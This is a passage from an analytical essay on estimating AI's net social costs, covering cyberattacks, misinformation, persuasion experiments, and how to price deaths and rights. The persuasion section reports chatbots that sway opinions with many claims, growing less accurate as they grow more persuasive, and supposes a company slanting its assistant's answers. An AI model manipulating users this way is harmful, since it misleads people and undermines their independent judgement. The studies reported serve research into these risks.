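An attack can have several causes. If AI made an attack affordable and a missing software update let it succeed, either taking away the AI or installing the update would have prevented the loss. An analyst who adds up the attributable fractions for AI, weak passwords and unpatched software could easily get more than 100%.

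The rise in Japan was steeper. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At the spring rate there would have been at most about 105, so at least 720 were extra. An eightfold rise is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, and AI may well have contributed.

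But 720 is not the number of breaches AI caused. Criminals were already using AI in the spring, so the comparison measures only the change since then. One break-in at a shared supplier could also lead hundreds of its customers to file reports. Investigators would need to count separate break-ins and find out how the intruders got in.

Evidence of AI's involvement is weakest for the technology failures of 11–17 November. They hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The failures drew attention to AI, but the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its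 outage.

Whether these failures are unusual depends on how many large outages happen in a normal week, and clusters also occur by chance. If large outages happened independently and averaged one a week, about one year in six would contain a calendar week with five or more. If they averaged one a fortnight, fewer than one year in a hundred would. Without a record of past outages, the cluster provides almost no evidence about AI.

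### What defenders gain and spend

The Associated Press reports an indirect link between AI and the National Security Agency's outage. Organisations are hurrying to fix flaws that AI has found, and hasty fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of patching. If that is right, the account should count the outage as a harm from defensive work and weigh it against the attacks that the patches prevent.

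If AI finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 firms use, and each firm spends $300 to install the fix, the total cost is $3 million. Without the fix, the flaw would have had a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage, so the fix prevents an expected loss of $5 million, for a net benefit of $2 million. But if a human researcher would have found the same flaw a month later, the firms would have paid for the fix anyway, and AI's benefit is only one month's reduction in risk.

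Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. Kaiser and Steinorth warn that attackers now exploit flaws within hours, so the discovery of a flaw may leave firms that patch slowly worse off.

They also claim a large saving for AI in defence. The average breach costs $3.62 million at organisations that use AI and automation extensively in security and $5.52 million at those that don't. This is a comparison of different organisations, and the first group may simply have better security teams. The saving also arises only if there is a breach. With a 5% chance of one each year, a $1.9 million saving is worth $95,000 a year, before subtracting the price of the tools. (The tools would be worth more if they also made breaches less likely.)

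Defensive tools that are well worth buying may only offset the advantage AI has given attackers. The damage column in this invented example counts lost resources but excludes stolen money.

| $ million a year | Damage from attacks | Spending on defence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Only attackers use AI | 150 | 40 | 190 |
| Both sides use AI | 100 | 70 | 170 |

The defenders' AI costs $30 million and prevents $50 million of damage, so a company selling it could truthfully claim a net benefit of $20 million. But the remaining damage is $100 million, the same as it would be in a world without AI, so society is $30 million worse off. AI would produce a net benefit for society only if the defenders' tools cut damage below $70 million. That is possible, because defenders can search their own software for flaws before attackers reach it.

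Firms left to themselves tend to spend too little on defence. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* defines the expected damage to society as (1 + *e*) × probability × loss, where loss is the firm's own and *e* is the damage to outsiders as a fraction of that loss.

The probability of a breach equals *a* ÷ (*a* + *d*), where *a* is the extent of the firm's AI use and *d* is its security spending. With *a* fixed at 1 and *d* in millions of dollars, a firm that spends $3 million has a 25% chance of a breach. Suppose a breach would cost the firm $16 million and *e* is 1.25, so outsiders would lose another $20 million.

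| $ million | Cheapest for the firm | Cheapest for society |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Firm's expected loss | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| **Total** | **12.0** | **11.0** |

Raising spending from $3 million to $5 million cuts the chance of a breach to 17% and saves society $1 million. The firm won't do it voluntarily, because its own costs would rise from $7 million to $7.7 million.

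Crime reports also omit the productivity that firms give up because AI is insecure. In the same model, a firm sometimes uses AI less when the AI becomes more capable. This happens when the firm can't limit what the system has access to and a breach would be very expensive, so better AI adds more to the expected damage than to output. The firm loses productivity by using less AI, even if nobody ever attacks it.

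## Misinformation: from exposure to damage

Fraud victims can usually report how much they lost. People who believe a false story about a vaccine or a candidate may never learn that it was false, and most of them lose no money. An estimate of the damage therefore has to follow the story from the screen to the harm:

Damage = people exposed × share of that exposure due to AI × share of those people whose belief changes × chance that the new belief changes what they do × cost of what they do

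Suppose ten million people see false claims about a vaccine, and a fifth of them would not have seen any without AI. Of that fifth, 2% come to believe the claims, a tenth of the new believers skip the vaccine as a result, and each skipped dose costs society $500. The damage is 10 million × 20% × 2% × 10% × $500 = $2 million. If each of the five numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could lie anywhere between about $8,000 and $486 million. (Faked voices that trick people into sending money belong with the fraud losses.)

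Exposure is the easiest step to observe. Fake clips of cats diving at the Olympics and rabbits on a trampoline have each had hundreds of millions of views, according to PBS's *AI content supercharges confusion and spreads misleading information, critics warn*. But believing the rabbits are real harms nobody. Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics' *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) finds synthetic content on most social media sites and proposes research into how much it matters.

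AI's share of the exposure is harder to establish, because false stories were already common before generative AI. In their paper on the 2016 American election, Allcott and Gentzkow cite evidence that the most popular fake stories were shared more widely on Facebook than the most popular mainstream ones. If an AI-written hoax replaces a human-written one in someone's feed, AI has not increased that person's exposure.

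### What the $78 billion figure contains

The most repeated estimate of the damage, $78 billion a year worldwide, comes from CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Bad Actors on the Internet* (2019) and does not use this chain. CHEQ, a company that protects online advertisers, commissioned the work from Roberto Cavazos, an economist at the University of Baltimore.

| Part | $ billion | Where the number comes from |
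|---|---|---|
| Stock market losses | 39 | 0.05% of the value of the world's stock markets |
| Financial misinformation, US | 17 | Losses from misleading advice on retirement savings |
| Reputation management | 9.54 | Forecast size of the social media management market in 2022 |
| Health misinformation, US | 9 | Cost of vaccine-preventable disease among adults |
| Platform safety | 3 | Twitter's revenue, which Facebook said its safety budget exceeded |
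| Political spending | 0.4 | 2% of election spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | 0.25 | Roughly the advertising revenue of extremist and disinformation sites |
| **Total** | **78.2** | Published as 78 |

Stock market losses make up half of the total. CHEQ's report describes "up to 0.05%" of market value as at risk but counts the full 0.05% as a yearly loss. However, Cavazos said in Institutional Investor's *Fake News Creates Real Losses* that the figure was a lower bound from a simulation.

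The report's main example is a false ABC story from December 2017 about testimony against Donald Trump. American shares lost $341 billion in 28 minutes but recovered 85% of that by the end of the day, leaving a loss of $51 billion. MediaPost's *Do Not Conflate Mistakes With Fake News* reasonably objects that the story was a journalistic mistake.

Much of the loss that remains after such a reversal is a transfer between investors. If a frightened investor sells a $100 share for $95 and the price then recovers, she loses $5 and the buyer gains $5. Anyone who held on loses nothing. Society loses the time and fees spent on needless trading, and perhaps some good projects that companies could not finance while their shares were down. Those costs could be substantial, but a percentage of market value doesn't measure them.

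Several of the other figures cover much more than fake news. The $9 billion includes illness among people who missed a vaccine because they forgot or couldn't get an appointment. The retirement figure concerns financial advisers, and any excess fees they collected are a transfer from savers. Platform safety is a real resource cost, but Facebook's budget also covers work unrelated to false stories, and the $3 billion is another company's revenue.

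Some of the errors make the estimate too high and others make it too low, so the true cost of false stories in 2019 could have been more or less than $78 billion. The health and retirement figures cover only the United States, and the total leaves out harms that have no market price.

Generative AI did not cause whatever damage the $78 billion figure measures. The 2019 report appeared three years before ChatGPT and treats AI fakes as an emerging threat. CHEQ was still promoting the figure in August 2023, in *The $78 Billion Problem*. At best, the figure is a baseline. To find AI's contribution, an analyst would have to measure the same damage today, subtract the 2019 level, and remove the effect of everything else that has changed.

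### How far a conversation moves opinions

The link from exposure to belief has the best evidence because several large experiments have tested it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who chatted with one of 19 AI models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive chat.

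*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in conversations with 6,923 people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tests a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents.

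| Experiment | People | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 707 British issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36–42% remained after a month (one model) |
| AI against human persuaders | 2,782 who answered again | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Harris or Trump | Over 2,300 | 2–3 points | About a third remained after a month |
| College fees for immigrants | 5,198 | Support up about 13 percentage points | Up about 5 points after five weeks |

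The first three rows show average shifts on a scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. An average shift of 9 points could mean that everyone moved about 9 points, or that a tenth of the participants moved 90 points and the rest didn't move. The damage formula uses the share of people who move far enough to act differently, which can't be calculated from an average shift alone.

When to measure the effect depends on the harm. A false belief about where to vote does its damage within a day, so the immediate effect matters. Opposition to a vaccine programme does more damage the longer it lasts, so the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 removes 85% of the apparent effect there.

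The size of the shift also depends on the topic. Lin and colleagues found only a small shift in a presidential race, where most voters already had firm opinions. Scientific American reports larger shifts among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest shift, more than 10 points, was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

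AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying many claims. In the contest with human experts, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, the number fell to about 12 and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

Many of those claims can be wrong. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, but the settings that made it more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Their figures imply that this 69% increase in persuasion would come with a sevenfold increase in inaccurate claims, from about 0.9 per conversation to 6.6.

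Falsehood itself does not appear to make AI more persuasive. Telling one model to make up information did not significantly increase its persuasive effect. But participants in the 2026 contest couldn't screen out errors. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's statements that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

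### From opinions to actions

A conversation with AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI asked participants to support real petitions. Signing required a name and an email address. People who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

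These results undermine the damage formula, which assumes that people act because their beliefs have changed. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

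Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that opposes a vaccine. It convinces 50 of them, and five of the 50 skip the vaccine. Another 100 already distrusted the vaccine but had meant to get it anyway, and the chatbot persuades 20 of them to skip it. In total, 25 people skip the vaccine because of the chatbot, but the formula counts only the first five. An experiment that measured only beliefs would also miss the other 20.

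The petition results may not carry over to decisions with more serious consequences, such as refusing a vaccine. Such effects also may not last. In the 2026 contest, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

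### Why a paid study overstates the effect at large

Most participants in these experiments were online workers paid to take part. In ordinary life, people can scroll past a political message, and they also hear from the other side. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Chen and colleagues tested how many people would talk to a political chatbot without being recruited for a study. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes, even if each conversation worked as well as in the experiment. That is one vote for every 2,300 people shown the advertisement, compared with one for every 20 people who have the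 conversation.

Their paper also estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation deliberately uses the lowest, 1%, and assumes that the chatbot keeps its full effect. At 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The published figures are therefore best read as an upper limit on the chatbot's cost advantage.

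This obstacle is smaller if persuasion comes from an assistant that people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A company that slanted its assistant's answers would not need to pay to reach them. Even if each conversation had only a tiny effect, the total could be large because there would be so many conversations.

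### Elections and general distrust

According to Hackenburg and colleagues, there are reports that political campaigns, and groups that try to sway opinion in secret, already have AI exchange messages with voters. Such reports establish that voters were exposed to AI, but not whether it affected the result. Each election happens only once, so there is no identical electorate without AI to compare it with. If AI moved the vote by a tenth of a percentage point, nobody could separate that from the effects of the economy, the candidates and the weather.

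Researchers who expect AI misinformation to have little effect rely partly on what they know about older methods of persuasion. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that fears about AI are probably exaggerated, because most people will keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to produce at scale. It predicts larger effects in other cases, such as when governments that control AI development build their preferred narratives into the technology.

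Critics reply that the main harm is general distrust. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a real recording can call it fake. *AI and the Compounding Misinformation Crises* recounts that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". The damage formula leaves out this harm, because voters can wrongly dismiss the recording without ever having seen a fake.

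A study could record this harm as an improvement. In an invented example, a voter sees 100 clips, 95 real and five fake, and can't tell them apart. If she believes them all, she makes five mistakes. If worry about AI leads her to reject a fifth of the clips at random, she rejects 19 real ones and one fake, and still believes the other four fakes, so she makes 23 mistakes. A study that measured only her belief in the fakes would record a fall from five mistakes to four.

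The example shows only that distrust could do more harm than the fakes. If she learned to reject mainly the fakes, her scepticism would be a benefit. Surveys of trust alone can't settle this, because trust was falling before generative AI could have had much effect on it. CHEQ reported that trust in the news media dropped from 55% in 2015 to 32% in 2019.

Researchers could get better evidence by showing people a mix of real and fake recordings, warning a random half of the participants about AI, and counting how often each group believed fakes or dismissed real recordings. This would still measure only the effect of one more warning, since all the participants would already have heard about AI. Even with a reliable count of wrongly dismissed recordings, researchers would still have to put a price on the harm to democracy.

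### AI that corrects false beliefs

AI can correct false beliefs with the same abilities that let it spread them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies led by Thomas Costello. In one, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the researchers followed participants for two months. In the other, AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. A net account that included only the second study would wrongly treat AI's effect on beliefs as purely harmful.

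AI can also check claims for many more people than human fact-checkers can reach, though perhaps less well. Suppose a human-written check corrects 10% of its readers and reaches 10,000 people, while an AI check corrects 6% and reaches 100,000. The human check corrects 1,000 people and the AI check corrects 6,000. But if the AI check replaces the human one for the same 10,000 readers, it corrects only 600 people, 400 fewer than the human check would have.

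Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, gathers studies that compare chatbots with different alternatives. (He also worked on the three sets of experiments led by Hackenburg.)

| What people would otherwise have used | Effect of the chatbot on accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information on the topic | Better |
| Their own web search | No clear difference |
| Scientific text written by experts | Sometimes better, sometimes equal, sometimes worse |
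| Fact-checks designed by human researchers | Worse |

Most of these studies used old versions of ChatGPT, and current models may do better in every row. How much they help, and possibly whether they help or harm, would still depend on the alternative.

Suppose 60 out of 100 people who ask a chatbot about vaccine safety end up with the right answer. Without the chatbot, 50% of those who read nothing would have been right, 60% of those who searched the web, and 70% of those who read expert text. If 50 of the 100 would have read nothing, 40 would have searched the web and 10 would have read expert text, then 56 would have been right without the chatbot, so it adds four correct answers. If instead 10 would have read nothing, 40 would have searched and 50 would have read expert text, then 64 would have been right without it, so the same chatbot reduces the number of correct answers by four.

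The same is true of political persuasion. A chatbot that makes some false claims does harm if the voter would otherwise have read a careful newspaper, but it may do good if it replaces a more misleading advertisement. Tappin points out that political advertising is full of spin and selective evidence. To measure the net effect, researchers therefore need data on what people stop reading, watching or discussing when they turn to AI. They could get it from time-use diaries or from experiments in which some people give up chatbots.

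The missing baseline also creates a legal problem. As Tappin describes it, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But he finds nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different version of the same AI, or whatever else the person would have read.

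## Harms that have no agreed price

Damage to democracy, a death, a biased rejection and a lost skill have no obvious price. Analysts leave such harms out of net accounts for three reasons, which they often confuse. A harm may be hard to measure, as when nobody knows how many people a chatbot has talked out of seeing a doctor. It may be measurable but have no market price. An auditor can count how many more qualified women than men a hiring program rejects, for example, but nobody buys or sells those rejections. Or it may be impossible to compare with money on a common scale, as some philosophers believe of the loss of a friendship or a life. Better data can solve a measurement problem, and a good survey can sometimes supply a missing price, but neither would help if no common scale exists.

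### Putting a value on a small risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL), which researchers used above to price deaths from air pollution, is

VSL = what each person would pay to reduce a risk of death ÷ the size of the reduction

If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the $14.2 million figure for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes.

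Economists infer these payments from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs or from stated-preference surveys, which ask about hypothetical choices. The $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus came from such a survey. These surveys work poorly for tiny risks. For example, someone may offer $50 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and the same amount to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, which implies a VSL of $500,000 in the first case and $5 million in the second.

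A single value of a statistical life gives a death at 16 the same value as a death at 80. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health services use to compare treatments, instead multiply each year of life by a weight, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health. A teenager who would have lived another 65 years at a weight of 0.9 loses 58.5 QALYs, while an 80-year-old with eight years left at 0.7 loses 5.6. QALYs also cover illness, so two years of depression that lower the weight from 0.9 to 0.6 count as a loss of 0.6 QALYs. Disability advocates object that the method counts a year of a disabled person's life for less. QALYs also cannot measure lost privacy or unfair treatment.

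Distributional weights are the income weights that lowered the invented chatbot's net benefit earlier. The analyst multiplies each gain or loss by

Weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^η

where η (eta) sets how strongly the account favours poorer people. Freeman and Groom's recommended value of 1.25 produced the weight of 2.4 for the fraud victims, who had half the average income. Someone on twice the average would have a weight of 0.4. With η at zero, every dollar counts the same.

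### Ten deaths and $172 billion

If chatbots caused ten deaths a year in the United States, the deaths would cost $142 million at $14.2 million each, or 0.08% of the $172 billion surplus. About 12,100 deaths a year would cancel the surplus.

This comparison shows that, if both figures are roughly right, abolishing generative AI to prevent those deaths would cost its users far more than people normally pay for the same amount of safety. The conclusion would hold even if the surplus were a tenth as large and there were ten times as many deaths.

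But the comparison, like the invented chatbot's total, doesn't show whether cheaper remedies are worth their cost. Spending $50 million on better responses to users in crisis would be worthwhile if it prevented six of the deaths, a benefit of $85 million.

The total also hides who bears the loss. The table divides the same $142 million among different numbers of people at risk.

| People who share the risk | Yearly risk for each | Value of that risk to each |
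|---|---|---|
| All 115 million users | 1 in 11.5 million | $1.23 |
| 1 million vulnerable users | 1 in 100,000 | $142 |
| 100,000 vulnerable users | 1 in 10,000 | $1,420 |

The average user gains about $1,500 a year from AI, but the median user gains only about $137. If the danger falls on a million people who are lonely or unwell, and they value AI as other people do, it cancels the whole gain of a typical member of that group. If it falls on 100,000, it cancels nearly all of even an average gain. (Users who knew the risk would already have allowed for it when they answered the survey, but hardly anyone can know these odds.)

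Consent matters too. *Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman, 2002) argues this by comparing three activities that each carry a risk of slightly less than one in a million: a day of downhill skiing, a day of work on a building site, and drinking about 20 litres of water with arsenic at the old American legal limit. Most people think the government has a stronger duty to deal with the water than with the skiing, because skiers choose their risk and nobody agrees to arsenic in the tap water. Chatbot users fall somewhere between skiers and water drinkers, because they chose the product but not the chance that it will encourage a suicidal thought.

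The sum also leaves out responsibility. A death counts as $14.2 million whether it resulted from a defect that the company knew about and concealed or nobody could have foreseen it.

### The case against pricing

Heinzerling and Ackerman, a law professor and an economist, reject the value of a statistical life (VSL) altogether. When they wrote, the usual figure was $6.3 million, based on people paying $6.30 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. They argue that if a life is beyond price, so is a millionth of a life. They also object that the method counts what people would pay to protect themselves but ignores what they would give to protect someone else.

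Their complaint that pricing treats citizens as shoppers is harder to answer. They cite the philosopher Mark Sagoff, whose students opposed a ski resort in a wilderness area but would have skied there if someone built it. Similarly, some of the American parents in the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues wanted AI kept from all students but would still pay for their own child to have it. An account based on willingness to pay would include what these people would buy but not their objections to it.

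Good prices are also expensive to produce, so analysts borrow prices estimated for other harms. In its original analysis of arsenic, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued non-fatal bladder cancer with a figure for chronic bronchitis, because nobody had estimated one for bladder cancer. Acemoglu similarly used an estimate of the harm from social media for the harm from manipulative AI.

The usual reply, from Sunstein among others, is that refusing to name a price doesn't avoid the trade-off. Suppose a regulator requires a safety check that costs $50 million and saves two lives, then rejects one that costs $100 million and saves one. It has acted as if a life were worth between $25 million and $100 million. If another agency rejects a measure that would save a life for $1 million, moving money from the regulator to that agency would save more people at no extra cost.

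Heinzerling and Ackerman describe a well-known version of this argument, a study that concluded the United States could save up to 60,000 more lives a year by moving money to the cheapest measures. They answer that some of the absurd costs in this literature are for rules that never existed. One table lists pollution controls for paper mills at costs of up to $99 billion per year of life saved, but the government had never proposed any of them.

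The claim that a tiny share of a priceless thing must itself be priceless seems weak, since people accept a small risk of death when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper. The objections about consent and citizenship are stronger. They suggest that the right price for a risk people accept may be much too low for one that a company imposes on them. The price implied by a regulator's decisions also only describes those decisions, and the regulator might have good reason to spend more per life on a hazard that nobody agreed to.

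Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, would replace dollars with estimates of each person's well-being and give extra weight to people who are worse off. This answers much of the fairness complaint, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Leaving them out is also a choice, because it sets η at zero. Even using one VSL for everybody is a form of weighting, since rich people would pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk.

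### Values without a common scale

Values are incommensurable when no common scale measures them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers use the word even when people can rank the options, as when oatmeal is clearly the better breakfast but nobody can say by how much. Others, including Joseph Raz, use it only when neither option is better and the two aren't equally good.

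The main argument that two options can be neither equally good nor one better than the other is the small-improvement argument. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) illustrates it with a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, neither of which seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was. If the two careers had been equally good, the improved legal career would now be better than the philosophical one, but to most people it doesn't seem to be. If these judgments are right, neither of the original careers was better, and they were not equally good.

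Chang uses the example of coffee and tea to answer the objection that one career really is better and we just don't know which. A person can know that neither drink tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better to her than the coffee. Nobody else is in a position to correct her about her own taste. The philosopher John Broome instead explains these as borderline cases of "better", which he treats as a vague word like "bald".

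Raz concludes that the options cannot be compared. Chang thinks they can, through a fourth relation that she calls being "on a par". She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, and imagines a line of sculptors running from Michelangelo to a hopeless one, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with the hopeless sculptor because he is plainly more creative. One small step along the line can't make a comparison impossible, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo.

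Whichever explanation is right, the argument matters for close decisions about AI. Suppose a city must choose between two programs that check benefit claims. One searches claimants' bank records and saves $2 million more than the other, which does not search them. If the councillors find neither program better, they still won't after learning that the intrusive one saves another $1,000. In a cost-benefit analysis at the break-even point, however, one extra dollar of savings would be enough to change the result.

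Large differences can still settle a choice. Chang accepts that a big enough pay rise would make the legal career better, and that a superb example of one kind of good is usually better than a pitiful example of another. Incommensurability is therefore a serious problem when the net figure is close to zero, but less of one when the ratio is 1,200 to 1, as in the example of the ten deaths.

Raz also has an argument that doesn't depend on close cases. According to Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001), Raz holds that refusing to sell a friendship for cash is part of being a friend, and that only someone who believes friendship and money are incomparable can have friends. Yet people move away from friends for better pay. Similarly, many people who would refuse any sum to let a stranger die would spend only so much to rescue a sailor from a sunken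 submarine. Chang objects that someone who thinks a friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still be a friend.

Her objection seems right, but Raz's contrast between selling and budgeting is still useful because it distinguishes decisions that could produce the same dollar figures. A hospital that buys a cheaper, slightly less accurate scanner program to pay for more nurses is budgeting. A company that leaves a lethal fault in its chatbot because lawsuits would cost less than the repair is much closer to selling.

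Raz (1999) argues in *Incommensurability and agency* that incommensurable values can leave people with incommensurable reasons for action. If some values are incomparable, analysts can rule out bad options but can't calculate which of the rest to choose. For a public decision, someone with the authority would then have to choose among them.

### Deaths, discrimination, privacy and skill

For deaths, the main obstacle is measurement. Several American families have sued chatbot makers over the suicides of relatives, but lawsuits can't establish the net effect on suicide. Suppose that without chatbots, 14 in every 100,000 users would take their own lives in a year, which is roughly the national rate. That is about 16,000 of 115 million users. If chatbots raised or lowered the number by just 1%, the change would be about 160 lives, valued at $2.3 billion. A list of known cases wouldn't show either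 change, and people whom a chatbot helped to stay alive rarely appear in court records. Uncertainty about how many lives are affected, and even about whether chatbots cause or prevent more suicides, matters far more than whether the value of a statistical life should be $10 million or $20 million.

Discrimination is easier to detect, but a price leaves out much of what is wrong with it. Suppose a biased hiring program gives a $60,000 job to a man instead of an equally able woman. His gain cancels her loss, so the account shows no harm. Distributional weights don't help if their incomes are similar. Researchers could ask people what they would pay for fair hiring, but a minority's protection would then depend on how much the majority would pay for it.

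There isn't even an agreed list of harms to count. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) cites a database of 777 AI risks drawn from 43 classifications. The paper says researchers should justify how serious a difference in treatment must be to count as a harm, which is partly a moral judgement.

Courts have put prices on lost privacy. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) cites a case in which a European Union court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data had gone unlawfully to a country outside the EU. If an AI company did the same to a million people, the same award to each would total €400 million. But the award compensates someone for a wrong, and nobody can pay it in advance for permission to break the law. When an analyst enters it in a net account, it works like a fee for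 that permission, because a large enough benefit to other people outweighs it.

Part of the skill loss that Shen and Tamkin's quiz points to has a fairly clear price. Suppose a company loses access to AI for two days a year, and each of those days costs it an extra $20,000 because staff have forgotten how to work without it. The lost skill then costs $40,000 a year, which the company can compare with the value of the time AI saves. That figure leaves out any value people place on being able to think a problem through, whether or not the ability ever earns them money. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* would count that ability as a benefit in itself, because it defines value by what people are able to do and be.

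### Where the EU weighs and where it forbids

The EU's AI Act combines weighing with fixed limits. Gasiola and colleagues describe three levels of risk. The Act bans some uses, such as systems that infer employees' emotions at work. It allows high-risk uses, such as helping judges to interpret the law, if the provider reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It leaves most other uses alone.

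The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The obvious way to combine them is expected risk:

Expected risk = sum over all harms of (probability × severity)

Multiplying severity by probability can rank a common nuisance above a disaster. A harm with a severity of a million and a one-in-a-million chance scores 1, while a nuisance with a severity of 10 and a 50% chance scores 5. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act instead gives priority to severity. For example, the ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places applies without any estimate of how often the practice would harm someone.

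Even the bans involve some weighing. Employers may use emotion recognition for medical or security reasons, and the police ban has exceptions too. Gasiola and colleagues interpret these exceptions as cases where the purpose is important enough to justify the intrusion. They think only the core of a fundamental right is protected regardless of the purpose.

The weighing under the Act need not be done in money. In its assessment of the law, the Commission concluded that the law's effect on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking intrusions from mild to severe, partly by looking at how courts decide between competing rights. This avoids setting a price, but a ranking alone can't establish how many mild intrusions outweigh one severe one. That problem arises when an AI system slightly affects millions of people.

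Companies make many of these assessments themselves, so they can choose the method that suits them, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A company that tests 1,000 conversations and finds no harm might report a probability of zero. But if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about nine out of ten such tests would find nothing. A chatbot with that rate and ten million conversations a day would cause harm in about 1,000 of them.

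### Floors that no total may override

Some proposals would apply limits to the net account itself. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* sets three conditions for calling a use of AI net-positive:

- Its effect on people's capacity to live well, after adjusting for risk, is positive compared with a credible baseline.
- It breaches no floor for basic well-being, people's control over their own lives, rights, fair distribution, safety or the environment.
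- No group suffers severe or irreversible harm that the total hides.

The third condition would catch the concentrated risk in the table of vulnerable users, which a simple total misses. How the conditions apply to the ten deaths is less clear. Death is irreversible, so if any ten people count as a group, chatbots fail the test, but so would cars, most medicines and swimming pools. To be usable, the test has to allow some risk of death, and somebody must decide how much.

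One possible floor is a limit of one death a year per million users, which would allow 115 deaths among 115 million users. One per ten million would allow about 11. Suppose the stricter limit made chatbots less useful, costing users $5 billion a year. It would prevent at most about 104 deaths, so each would cost at least $48 million to prevent. A legislature that knew these figures would be accepting or rejecting that price when it chose between the limits.

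*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* acknowledges that floors need democratic and constitutional justification and are not technical facts. It also allows several ways of enforcing them, which have different effects. If falling below a floor carries a steep penalty, a large enough gain can still outweigh it. No gain can justify crossing a hard floor, but a risk that stops just short of it may carry no penalty at all.

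According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. An AI system that killed 49 people and damaged nothing would fall below both limits. If the limits mark equally serious events, they imply a value of about $20 million per casualty, which is not far from the official value of a statistical life (VSL).

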